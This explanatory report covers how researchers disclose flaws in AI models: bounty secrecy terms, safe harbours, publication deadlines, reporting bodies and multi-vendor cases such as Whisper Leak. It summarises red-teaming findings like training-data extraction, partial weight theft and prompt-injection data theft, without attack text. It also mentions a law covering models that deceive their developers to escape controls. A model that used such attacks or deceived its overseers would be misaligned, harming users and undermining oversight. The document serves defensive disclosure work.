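On a strict reading, a researcher who gets no reply from OpenAI still has to keep quiet, because the company only "aims" to give permission to publish within 90 days and its rules don't cover cases where it never replies. If she publishes anyway, she may lose her reward and the company's promise not to take legal action, which covers research "conducted according to these guidelines". She could argue that OpenAI had committed itself to cooperating with finders and fixing valid vulnerabilities in a timely manner. That sounds like a good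 argument, but she wouldn't know whether a court would accept it.

Without the bounty, she could have chosen a publication date even though nobody replied. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem in their model rules by asking finders to keep details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days. OpenAI could do the same by granting permission to publish automatically after 90 days unless it gives a specific reason for more time. It would still have time to make repairs, and a lost email could no longer block publication indefinitely.

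Researchers also need to be careful about how they announce a deadline. OpenAI requires disclosure to be "unconditional" and withdraws its protection from anyone who uses threats to get a response. "Pay me or I will publish" is extortion, but a cautious lawyer could also read "fix this by June or I will publish" as a threat. It is safer to give the planned date as information, offer to discuss it, and ask for nothing in return.

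A researcher who cares more about publishing than about money can ask the company to agree in writing to a fixed publication date before she submits her report. If the company refuses, she can look for an unpaid reporting channel, though its rules may also restrict publication. Reporting outside any programme avoids these restrictions but may leave her without the developer's protection.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

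Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. One, the legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The developer would treat their testing as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

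The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, give them a transparent way to appeal, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It would also run an access programme with independent and timely review, and could not refuse research just because the results might embarrass it.

Neither promise would protect a researcher from prosecution, because a company cannot waive criminal law. This matters most for image and video generators, since in some places it is illegal to produce certain images even to show that a model will make them. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance or, where necessary, pass laws to protect this kind of testing.

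A promise not to sue honest researchers would do little to protect criminals who pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues say that protection would depend on people's conduct, which they might have to justify in court. Somebody who used a jailbreak to commit fraud, or never reported the jailbreak, would have broken the rules and could still be sued.

This answer works less well for account suspensions. A court can look at the evidence months later, but a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the queries are arriving, when it may be unable to tell a careful researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and offer two remedies. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their access keys, or companies could suspend accounts first and hear appeals promptly.

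A developer would probably need to offer both advance approval and appeals. Advance approval would be quicker for researchers who got it, but companies could choose friendly partners, and researchers without an institution might have nobody to approve them. Appeals are open to everyone but can take long enough to ruin an experiment.

### Which developers have adopted one?

OpenAI was the first large AI developer to extend its safe harbour to some research on model safety, which it did after reading an early draft of the proposal. It now promises "Safe Harbor protection" for "model issues research", even though its security bounty doesn't pay for most of those issues. But OpenAI cannot waive other companies' rules. For instance, its separate safety bounty requires people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the tool operators' terms.

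Anthropic promises less, because its public bounty rules give it "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, though it says it will generally presume so if she follows the policy. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this wording in 2024 because it lets the company judge a dispute in which it has an interest. They thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was removing that wording.

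Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. A typical policy, published by IBM (2025) the same month, protected good-faith research into security flaws.

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a set of standard terms for testing AI that any company can adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and to "not bring legal action against you or report you". The terms closely follow the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. They cover only systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported while the programme is active.

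HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide adds that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. These principles would help the student in the earlier example, although she might still have to argue that publishing without permission was done in good faith.

HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A badge on a programme's page shows which it has adopted. Anthropic's former disclosure programme on HackerOne had the security version and no recorded choice on the AI one. That is weak evidence of reluctance, because Anthropic replaced the programme only a few months after the AI version appeared. Neither version changes what a bounty covers, so a company can promise not to sue a researcher for a jailbreak and still close her report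 as out of scope without reading much of it.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The strongest written protection is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market so they can study risks on the scale of a major accident or attack. Developers also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the findings, which covers closing their accounts as well as suing them.

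The evaluators must meet five conditions. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. Under the code, disclosure on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat. The disclosure procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

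If the student's finding had fallen under this rule, she could normally have published after about six weeks without anyone's permission. But the rule applies to evaluators the developer has accepted under its own selection criteria. A student who tests a chatbot from her ordinary account probably doesn't qualify, and the code doesn't require the developer to accept her application.

Developers also bring in model evaluators under a separate part of the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict confidentiality protocols. They get deeper access but may have to accept tighter limits on what they can say.

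Developers don't have to sign the code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how well these protections work.

### Researchers without a lawyer

A university or company researcher can ask a lawyer to read a bounty's terms, negotiate a publication date and answer a threatening letter. Her employer may also have a contract with the developer, or know somebody there who can restore an account. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Some outsiders never heard back about their applications.

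An unaffiliated researcher may risk her only account, her own money and her job prospects. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less elite researchers feared losing access and hurting their chances of working at the companies they tested. These fears may lead them to study safer subjects or show their results only to friends, even when the developer would not have punished them.

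Institutional support has disadvantages too. A university lawyer may advise waiting until every question is answered, and a company may not want to upset a supplier or customer. An independent researcher can decide for herself, unless she has signed a contract that gives someone else the decision.

A researcher can reduce her risk with little effort. Before testing, she should save a dated copy of the terms and the disclosure policy, because companies revise them, and ask in writing about anything borderline. During the test, she should use only her own accounts. If she comes across somebody else's data, she should stop, report it and delete her copy. If she gets a legal threat, she should talk to a lawyer before replying; some law school clinics offer free advice. She should read the secrecy clause most closely, and do so before she submits the report, while she can still choose another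 channel.

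## How long should a researcher wait for a reply before publishing?

Researchers who have kept the right to publish usually set a publication date before they first contact the developer. In computer security, the wait is most often 45 or 90 days. Security teams chose those periods for ordinary software, and the periods suit some AI flaws better than others. If the developer of a hosted model never replies, about 60 days is easier to defend than 90, because a company that ignores a report shouldn't get as much time as one that is fixing the flaw.

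### When the clock starts and stops

The waiting period normally begins when someone first tries to reach the developer, whether or not anyone reads the message. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from its first attempt to contact the developer. If the period began only with a reply, a developer could delay publication forever by never replying. The rule is unfair to a company whose spam filter caught the email, so a researcher who relies on the rule should have tried more than one address.

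A developer can usually get more time by promising a fix. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, may give a developer 14 extra days, but only if the developer commits to releasing the fix within them. A request for another month of investigation doesn't qualify. The team added this grace period after cases such as that of a company whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

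Project Zero also shortens its 90-day wait to seven days if attackers are already using a vulnerability, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims from knowing about it. If a developer says it won't fix a reported problem, the team can immediately publish the technical details with its own assessment of the developer's response. It reasons that a company that won't treat a report as a security problem has no security reason to keep it secret.

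That reasoning also applies to AI reports that a developer closes as out of scope, but less clearly, because the person who closed the report may only have meant that another team should deal with it. Before publishing, the finder can send one more email asking whether the company objects, which delays publication by a few days at most.

### CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC has used this deadline since announcing it in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It doesn't wait for a patch because, in its experience, people who find vulnerabilities and see no responsible way to publish them often feel forced to go public to pressure the developer. It publishes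 sooner if attackers are using the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

Google Project Zero adopted a deadline out of frustration, after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting developers set the timeline. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a developer now has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the release so that people have time to install it. If a company releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90.

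Between February 2015 and July 2025, developers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 Project Zero vulnerabilities within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, about 97% in total. Project Zero published only 60 without a patch. But these developers knew that the team would publish when the deadline passed, and Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline. A student who sets the same 90-day deadline can't expect a similar rate of fixes.

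Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced, within a week of each report, which company it wrote to, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The announcement is meant to alert companies further down the supply chain, because a fix often exists for some time before they ship it to their users (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team was still using a 90-day deadline in November 2026. The deadline for reports it sent to Apple on 30 October is 28 January 2027.

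### The deadlines that OpenAI and Anthropic set for others

AI developers also find vulnerabilities in other people's software, increasingly with their own models, and then wait for a reply themselves. OpenAI announced its rules for disclosing such vulnerabilities in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The table compares these rules with Anthropic's and with the two older policies.

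| | Basic deadline | Extension | If attackers are using it | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | Sooner | Publishes at the deadline |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days if a fix is coming | 7 days, plus 3 | Publishes at the deadline |
| Anthropic | 90 days, or the patch if earlier | 14 days on request | 7 days, plus 7 | Tries an outside coordinator after 30 days, then publishes at the deadline |
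| OpenAI | None | Not needed | May publish | May publish or go to a public body |

As written, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is the most lenient of the four about timing. OpenAI usually publishes only with the developer's consent, but it can publish without it if the developer is unreachable, unresponsive or unlikely to act. This flexibility helps volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time. It also means that nobody can tell in advance when OpenAI will publish without consent, and a deadline works partly because the developer knows the date.

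Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more definite. Its rule for unanswered emails is the most useful model for an individual because it brings in a coordinator before publication. Its wording on patches is less clear. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a patch comes on day 20, the first rule means sharing details that day, while the second means waiting until day 65. Both can hold if Anthropic publishes a summary first, but the security company VulnCheck called the policy contradictory. In June 2026, VulnCheck also complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them.

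Anthropic has since published many more, though its totals don't show whether each came out on time. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (71%) and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629 (12%). Many of the reports were recent, so the number patched should rise. But most of the acknowledged reports had not yet led to a known patch, so an acknowledgement doesn't show that the problem has been fixed.

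OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves more freedom to publish than they give people who report problems to them. OpenAI offers to agree on a publication date with the finder once it has a solution or sufficient mitigation in place. A version of the rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne asked finders to reveal nothing until they had its written confirmation. Neither rule covers what happens if the company doesn't reply, although both companies reserve the right to publish when someone else doesn't reply to them. Each could let outsiders follow the same rule it uses when others don't reply.

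### Four timelines from AI research

Two well-documented cases followed the 90-day custom closely. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT could reveal its training text, sometimes including strangers' contact details. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they had recovered a small part of the weights of some OpenAI models through the public programming interface. The two 2025 cases described earlier went very differently.

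| Finding | First private notice | Developer's response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | OpenAI discussed the details with the researchers | 28 November 2023, day 90 |
| Part of a hosted model | December 2023 | Google and OpenAI had both changed their interfaces by 3 March 2024 | March 2024, after about three months |
| Theft of data through Claude | 25 October 2025 | Anthropic closed the report within an hour and reversed itself by 30 October | Within five days |
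| xAI's leaked key | 2 March 2025, to one employee | None for almost two months; xAI replied within 12 hours once GitGuardian wrote to the company | End of April 2025, by another finder |

In the ChatGPT case, the 90 days began well after the researchers discovered the problem. According to their post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of them noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July, the team understood it on 31 July, and they sent OpenAI a draft 30 days later. In early August, several other people found the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly, though none of them realised that the text came from training data. OpenAI therefore got its full 90 days, but part of the finding was public before OpenAI received the draft. The researchers could have sent a one-page warning on 1 August and the draft later.

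They eventually published their method in full. Carlini and colleagues also published theirs but held back one result. They had asked OpenAI's permission before testing its models, and OpenAI confirmed that they had correctly calculated a measure of the size of two versions of GPT-3.5. A second post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that they kept those sizes private as part of their agreement with the company and destroyed the data. Withholding them took little away from the post, since readers could understand and check the method without the numbers. The researchers also warned several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them.

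These two cases show the process when everybody cooperates, and the researchers were unusually well placed to get cooperation. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one author of the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. In the 2025 cases, the length of the wait hardly mattered. Rehberger published after Anthropic wrongly refused his report, but left out the exact attack text. GitGuardian would have learned nothing by waiting 90 days from 2 March.

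### When there is no quick repair

Developers often repair a hosted model in two stages. They can block the known method within days by adding a filter or changing the programming interface, but removing the underlying weakness may take months of retraining, if anyone knows how to do it. According to the post on ChatGPT, OpenAI could easily stop the particular method it describes, but the model would still have memorised its training text, and a different method might extract it.

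An embargo is most useful until the first stage is complete, because it gives the developer time to protect its customers from the specific method about to be published. If the researcher also waits for the second stage, she may be waiting for the next model, and the developer has little reason to hurry.

Publishing after a partial repair shows everyone where to look for the next method. Nasr and colleagues accepted this risk because they wanted to warn people not to use such models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Most of those people had no connection with OpenAI and would not have learned about the problem from a private repair to ChatGPT.

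The difficulty of a problem is a reason to wait longer only if someone is working on it. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to standards. Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, but it kept Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, private for 216 days while the makers of processors and operating systems wrote defences. A finder can therefore ask the developer what it will do with an extra month, and agree to wait if the developer gives a date on which something will change.

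Some flaws can't be repaired, such as those in weights that people have already downloaded. Nasr and colleagues also sent early drafts to the creators of the downloadable models they had studied, such as LLaMA and Falcon. When a flaw can't be repaired, two or three weeks is probably enough for the developer to check the findings and write a warning. A longer embargo makes sense only if a specific party needs the time, such as a hospital that has to move its patient records off the affected model.

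### When somebody else may find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Nobody knows how often other people find and misuse AI flaws during an embargo, but suppose the chance is 10% each month. The chance that it happens within three months is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Within the nine months that a developer might spend on retraining, it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Whatever the true rate, the longer an embargo lasts, the less likely it is to still be protecting anyone, and users remain unaware of the danger throughout.

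AI tools are probably raising the rate at which different people independently find the same vulnerability in ordinary software. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system on a five-day embargo for a vulnerability called Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had found it independently broke the embargo within hours. Anthropic's models have flagged almost 38,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and anyone with a comparable model can search the same code.

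This evidence applies only partly to AI flaws. Nobody outside the company can scan a hosted model's code, and attackers have no patch to study after a repair, so there is little reason to add the 30 or 45 days that security teams allow for installation. But anyone with an account can stumble on a flaw in a chatbot, as several people did with ChatGPT in August 2023. A flaw that a user could find by accident should have a shorter embargo than one that took a specialist team six months to find.

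No deadline applies to findings that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not had the capacity to report. It is sensible to avoid overwhelming volunteers with reports, but someone else could rediscover any of those bugs as easily as a reported one with 80 days left before its deadline.

Researchers can also leak a vulnerability themselves by discussing it with a chatbot. In *Re*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) noted that most AI companies collect ordinary users' conversations for training by default. He worried little about this for vulnerabilities reported to that community's lists, because they allow embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes far longer. A 90-day embargo leaves more time for training, so a researcher who drafts her report with a chatbot would be safer turning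 off the collection first.

### Who can take the report next

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes two choices for a finder whose report goes unanswered. She can tell the developer that she is going to publish and then do so, or she can ask CERT/CC to help reach the developer. Several public bodies might also listen, but most have a narrower job than she would hope.

CERT/CC is the most practical choice for a vulnerability. It checks the report and decides whether to accept the case. If it does, it contacts the developer and initially plans to publish 45 days after its first contact attempt. It can't force anyone to fix the problem, and it may decline a case that is minor or where it can't add much. It passes on the finder's name unless the finder asks to stay anonymous.

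Its reach into AI is growing. The AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them through CERT/CC's ordinary form. It can also receive reports from FLARE-AI, a reporting system that counts safety problems as flaws even when there is no attacker. Carnegie Mellon University says that experts from both teams review these and arrange disclosure "if warranted". Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can therefore report it, but has no assurance that anyone will pursue the report.

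**National response teams** do similar work for their own countries. Under the European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, each member state names one team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure, and anyone who finds a vulnerability can ask that team to contact the company. The directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This includes flaws that let attackers steal data, and probably some kinds of prompt injection, but not a model's tendency to treat one ethnic group worse than another.

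**AI security institutes** understand flaws that have nothing to do with computer security, such as help with biological weapons. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models with the large developers, so their staff may know whom to call. But AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and the American centre works with companies voluntarily, so neither can order a developer to fix a flaw or answer an email. A finder can still ask them for help, which is most worth doing if the danger is severe and the method too sensitive to send to many people.

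**The EU AI Office**, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require changes. It acts on breaches of the AI Act and on risks to society at large, a much wider remit than security, but it doesn't process individual flaws. Businesses that build on a model have a formal right under the Act to complain to the Office about its developer, and a panel of scientific experts can alert the Office to a serious risk. An outside researcher has no such right and would need to persuade one of these businesses or the panel to act, or write to the Office informally. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but this is a slow way to get a reply from a developer.

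**California's SB 53**, a law on the most capable AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody does not qualify. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

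When a flaw involves no attacker, a researcher who gets no reply has few other places to report it. None of these bodies has a clear duty to handle a report that a hosted chatbot gives a wrong dose of medicine. In such a case it is often better to contact people who can protect those affected, such as a medical regulator or a patients' organisation, and to publish soon.

### Sixty days without an answer

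Suppose a researcher finds that a company's hosted assistant sometimes shows one customer pieces of another customer's files. She has tested it only with two accounts of her own and has not joined a bounty program, so she is free to choose when to publish. She writes to the company on Thursday 4 February 2027 and never gets a reply.

| Date | Day | What she does |
|---|---:|---|
| 4 February | 0 | Sends the full finding to the security address and to an employee in a different team. Says that she plans to publish on 5 April, and is happy to wait until 5 May if the company is working on a repair |
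| 9 February | 5 | Three business days have passed. Checks for bounced emails and tries another channel |
| 18 February | 14 | Sends a last reminder and reports the case to CERT/CC, telling the company that she has done so |
| 29 March | 53 | Tests the flaw again and sends the company and CERT/CC the text she plans to publish |
| 5 April | 60 | Publishes a warning to customers without the steps needed to repeat the attack |

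Fourteen days is a reasonable time to wait for a direct answer. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* says that, in 95% of the firm's past attempts, a company that hadn't replied within 14 days was unlikely to reply at all. This is a loosely worded claim from one small firm, but it agrees with the website studies, in which a first reminder sometimes helped and a second didn't. RCE Security publishes at that point, but two weeks seems too short in this case, because the company may never have received the message and its customers would be harmed by the mistake.

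If the researcher hands the case to CERT/CC on day 14 and it writes to the company at once, its 45-day period would end on day 59, just within a 60-day deadline. CERT/CC will probably need some days to assess the report first, and the researcher should then postpone publication to match. If she waited until day 30 to hand over the case, as Anthropic does, the 45 days would end on day 75, so Anthropic's timetable suits a 90-day deadline better than a 60-day one.

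Setting a shorter deadline when a company doesn't reply also gives it more reason to reply. Under a fixed 90-day deadline, a company that ignores the report gets as much time as one that assigns an engineer on the first day. Under this schedule, the company gets an extra month if it sends a two-line reply, and another 14 days, until 19 May, if it names a date for the repair.

Two events would change the plan. If somebody else describes the method publicly in March, keeping it secret will protect little, and the researcher should warn customers within a day or two. If the flaw has disappeared when she tests it on 29 March, the company may have fixed it without writing back, or the flaw may be intermittent and her tests may have missed it. She should run as many attempts as she did in February before telling anyone that it is safe.

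The schedule would be much shorter for a flaw that can cause harm without an attacker, such as a model recommending the wrong dose of medicine. Two weeks gives the company a chance to dispute the finding, and each additional week leaves patients at risk. The schedule doesn't suit release notices, because there is no repair to wait for.

### Publishing in full, in part or not at all

When the date arrives, the researcher still has to decide how much to reveal. Project Zero publishes nearly everything, including code that demonstrates the vulnerability, even when there is no patch. It argues that this barely helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one of the several steps an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another vulnerability. Defenders can use the details to judge how urgent a patch is and to check that it works.

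The first half of this argument is weak for many AI flaws. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of text that works as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot, which takes no skill. Project Zero itself observes that opportunistic attackers prefer disclosed flaws that need little further work, and a working jailbreak needs almost none.

The second half is stronger. *Securing AI*, published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that disclosures about machine learning should do more to inform users and to include working attacks. Organisations often adapt a model to their own purposes, so they may struggle to tell whether a flaw affects their version unless they can try the attack. For example, a bank that has fine-tuned a downloadable model can't do much if it is told only that "some models" leak their training data. This is a good reason to give the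 attack to the bank, and perhaps to anyone else who can show that they run the model, but a weaker reason to put it on a public website.

A reduced version leaves out the steps for reproducing the problem. In the leaking-files example, the researcher could name the product, describe what customers can see of one another's files, say when she tested it, list the company's failures to reply, and advise people not to upload anything confidential. Almost all the benefit to customers comes from that advice. But when customers can use a product safely only by knowing exactly which requests are dangerous, it is hard to warn them without also revealing the steps.

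Even a short warning gives attackers some information. Project Zero doubts that they learn much from hearing that a large program has a vulnerability somewhere, because finding it still takes expert work. Flaws in a chatbot are easier to find. If a well-known researcher announces that a particular assistant leaks customers' files, thousands of people will try to reproduce the leak that evening. The researcher can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by describing the leak without saying what kind of request causes it.

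Readers also have to take a reduced version on trust, and a company that ignored the report may now deny it. Letting CERT/CC or another independent expert reproduce the result helps, as does a technique Anthropic uses for its own findings. On the day it records a finding, Anthropic can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash in practice reveals nothing about the text, but it would change if anyone altered a word. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A student could do the same with her report on the first day to prove later what she knew and when, though this wouldn't prove that the company had read her email.

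Withholding everything is right less often than it feels. It leaves customers exposed to whoever finds the flaw next and puts no further pressure on a developer that has ignored one message. But for a few findings, even a careful summary could do great harm, and users could do nothing to protect themselves. The clearest example is a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon from a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can't fix those copies however long the researcher waits, so there is no natural date for publication. The researcher should still tell the developer and an AI security institute. She might also publish, without details, that the model's safeguards fail, which other researchers have probably guessed already.

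For most other flaws in hosted models, if nobody has replied by the announced date, the best default is to publish a reduced version that day. This keeps the finder's promise to publish, warns customers, and gives the developer one more chance to act before the method spreads. The finder can publish the rest once the flaw can no longer be exploited, or sooner if the method is already circulating.

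## How is a flaw that affects several developers disclosed?

If a flaw affects ten developers, the researcher who reports it needs ten contact addresses and one deadline that suits companies working at very different speeds. The first company to repair its product may also reveal the flaw, because anyone who notices the change can look for the same weakness in its competitors' products.

Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each company independently had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, with 11 recipients and about 43% with 28. Leaving some companies out reduces the risk, but those companies and their customers then learn of the flaw no sooner than attackers do.

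### The Whisper Leak notices

*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), describes a flaw that let someone watching a user's internet connection work out the topic of the user's encrypted conversation with a chatbot. In some countries, raising certain subjects can put a person in danger. The flaw came from the usual way of delivering a chatbot's answers, so much of the industry had it.

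The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response team. They sent detailed technical descriptions, along with demonstrations for providers that asked. They delayed publication until November, giving the companies about five months' notice.

| Outcome by November 2025 | Number of providers | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 28, according to the paper | The paper gives no list, but it tested services at 11 companies |
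| Deployed a fix | 4 named | OpenAI and xAI (August), Mistral (September), Microsoft (October) |
| Declined to fix it | Not given | Not named |
| Never answered, despite several follow-ups | "Several" | Not named |

The total of 28 providers is doubtful. The researchers tested 28 models, but only 11 companies were running them, so they may have counted models as providers. They may also have notified companies whose models they did not test. The four named companies are 14% of 28 providers or 36% of 11. These figures can't be used to calculate a reply rate, because the companies that declined also replied.

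Declining may sometimes have been reasonable. In the tests, Amazon's and Google's services leaked much less information than most others, and a company in that position could fairly decide that it had more urgent problems. The paper doesn't report what either company decided. McDonald and Bar Or also found that none of the defences they tried removed the risk completely, though they thought one of them probably made it too small to matter in practice.

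Leaving out the names is harder to defend. A customer of one of the other seven companies can look up how exposed its service was, but not whether the company has done anything since. The paper also links to code for repeating the experiments, so withholding the names gives these customers little protection. Listing the date of the notice and the response for each company would have helped them decide what to discuss with the company's chatbot.

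OpenAI's fix was visible in its public code by 12 September, when the researchers looked up the change they cite as evidence of it. A careful reader of that code could have guessed at the flaw two months before the paper came out, while Microsoft was still working on its own fix. The researchers could have avoided this by asking every company to release its fix on the same date, but OpenAI's customers would then have gone at least two more months without a protection that was ready.

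Letting each company go ahead was probably right in this case. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had publicly described a similar defence against a related flaw in March 2024, so attackers could learn little from OpenAI's change. A common date makes more sense when the repair shows how the attack works.

McDonald and Bar Or had advantages that most finders lack, including an employer with a team whose job is to notify other companies of flaws. Their employer was also one of the affected companies, and it was the last of the four companies named to deploy a fix. They do not say whether its timetable for the fix influenced the publication date.

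### One report for everybody

To spare finders most of this work, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, rules of engagement for people who test models, and a shared centre to distribute the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could direct reports to the right organisations. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". The finder would write one report and would not have to work out who was affected.

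FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, puts part of this into practice. They designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A finder goes through these steps:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether somebody could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
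2. She fills in a form that adapts to her answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can complete up to 30.
3. The system turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
4. She downloads the file and sends it herself, or picks recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If she has named a model, the system suggests its developer.
5. The system sends the report to everyone she has chosen, by email or directly into their own software.

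The form also has fields for whether the finding is already public and when the researcher plans to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but among existing forms, only those of CERT/CC and Google's bounty program include it. The information matters even more when a report goes to many recipients, because one early publication ends the embargo for all of them.

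FLARE-AI helps more with sending a report than with getting an answer. It cannot make a company reply, and somebody still has to agree on a date with the companies and follow up with the slow ones. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, but the designers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. For now, someone who finds a flaw like Whisper Leak would still need a coordinator with staff, such as CERT/CC.

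### When developers disagree about what counts as a flaw

Two developers may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure to make such decisions less arbitrary. It starts with the model card, a document that describes a model for its users. The developer would have to state the model's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and its scope (its limits, and the known problems that the developer won't fix within a year).

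A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs and argue that they contradict the model card. The developer would check that the samples support the argument, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could settle the dispute by examining the developer's confidential data without publishing it. After the developer accepted a report, the system would keep the samples and test later versions of the model for the same flaw.

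The appeal is the most useful part, because a finder whose report is rejected currently has little choice but to complain in public. But the procedure covers one developer at a time, and each model is judged by its own card. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse card for a model that Mistral intended others to build on. A finder could send the same evidence about both models, have one report accepted and the other rejected, and have no grounds for appeal.

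The procedure also gives developers a reason to be vague, since they can violate only what they have promised. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, under which a use of a general-purpose model falls within the card's scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people are enough, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own models.

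### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the procedure that Cattell and others ran in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers had deliberately written a model card for OLMo with claims that the model could not meet. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

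Reviewers asked whether a reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model behaved well.

The reviewers soon ran short of time. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needed its own peer review. The reviewers checked reports quickly at first and sent most back at that stage, usually because a participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a pattern. To keep participants engaged, they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw.

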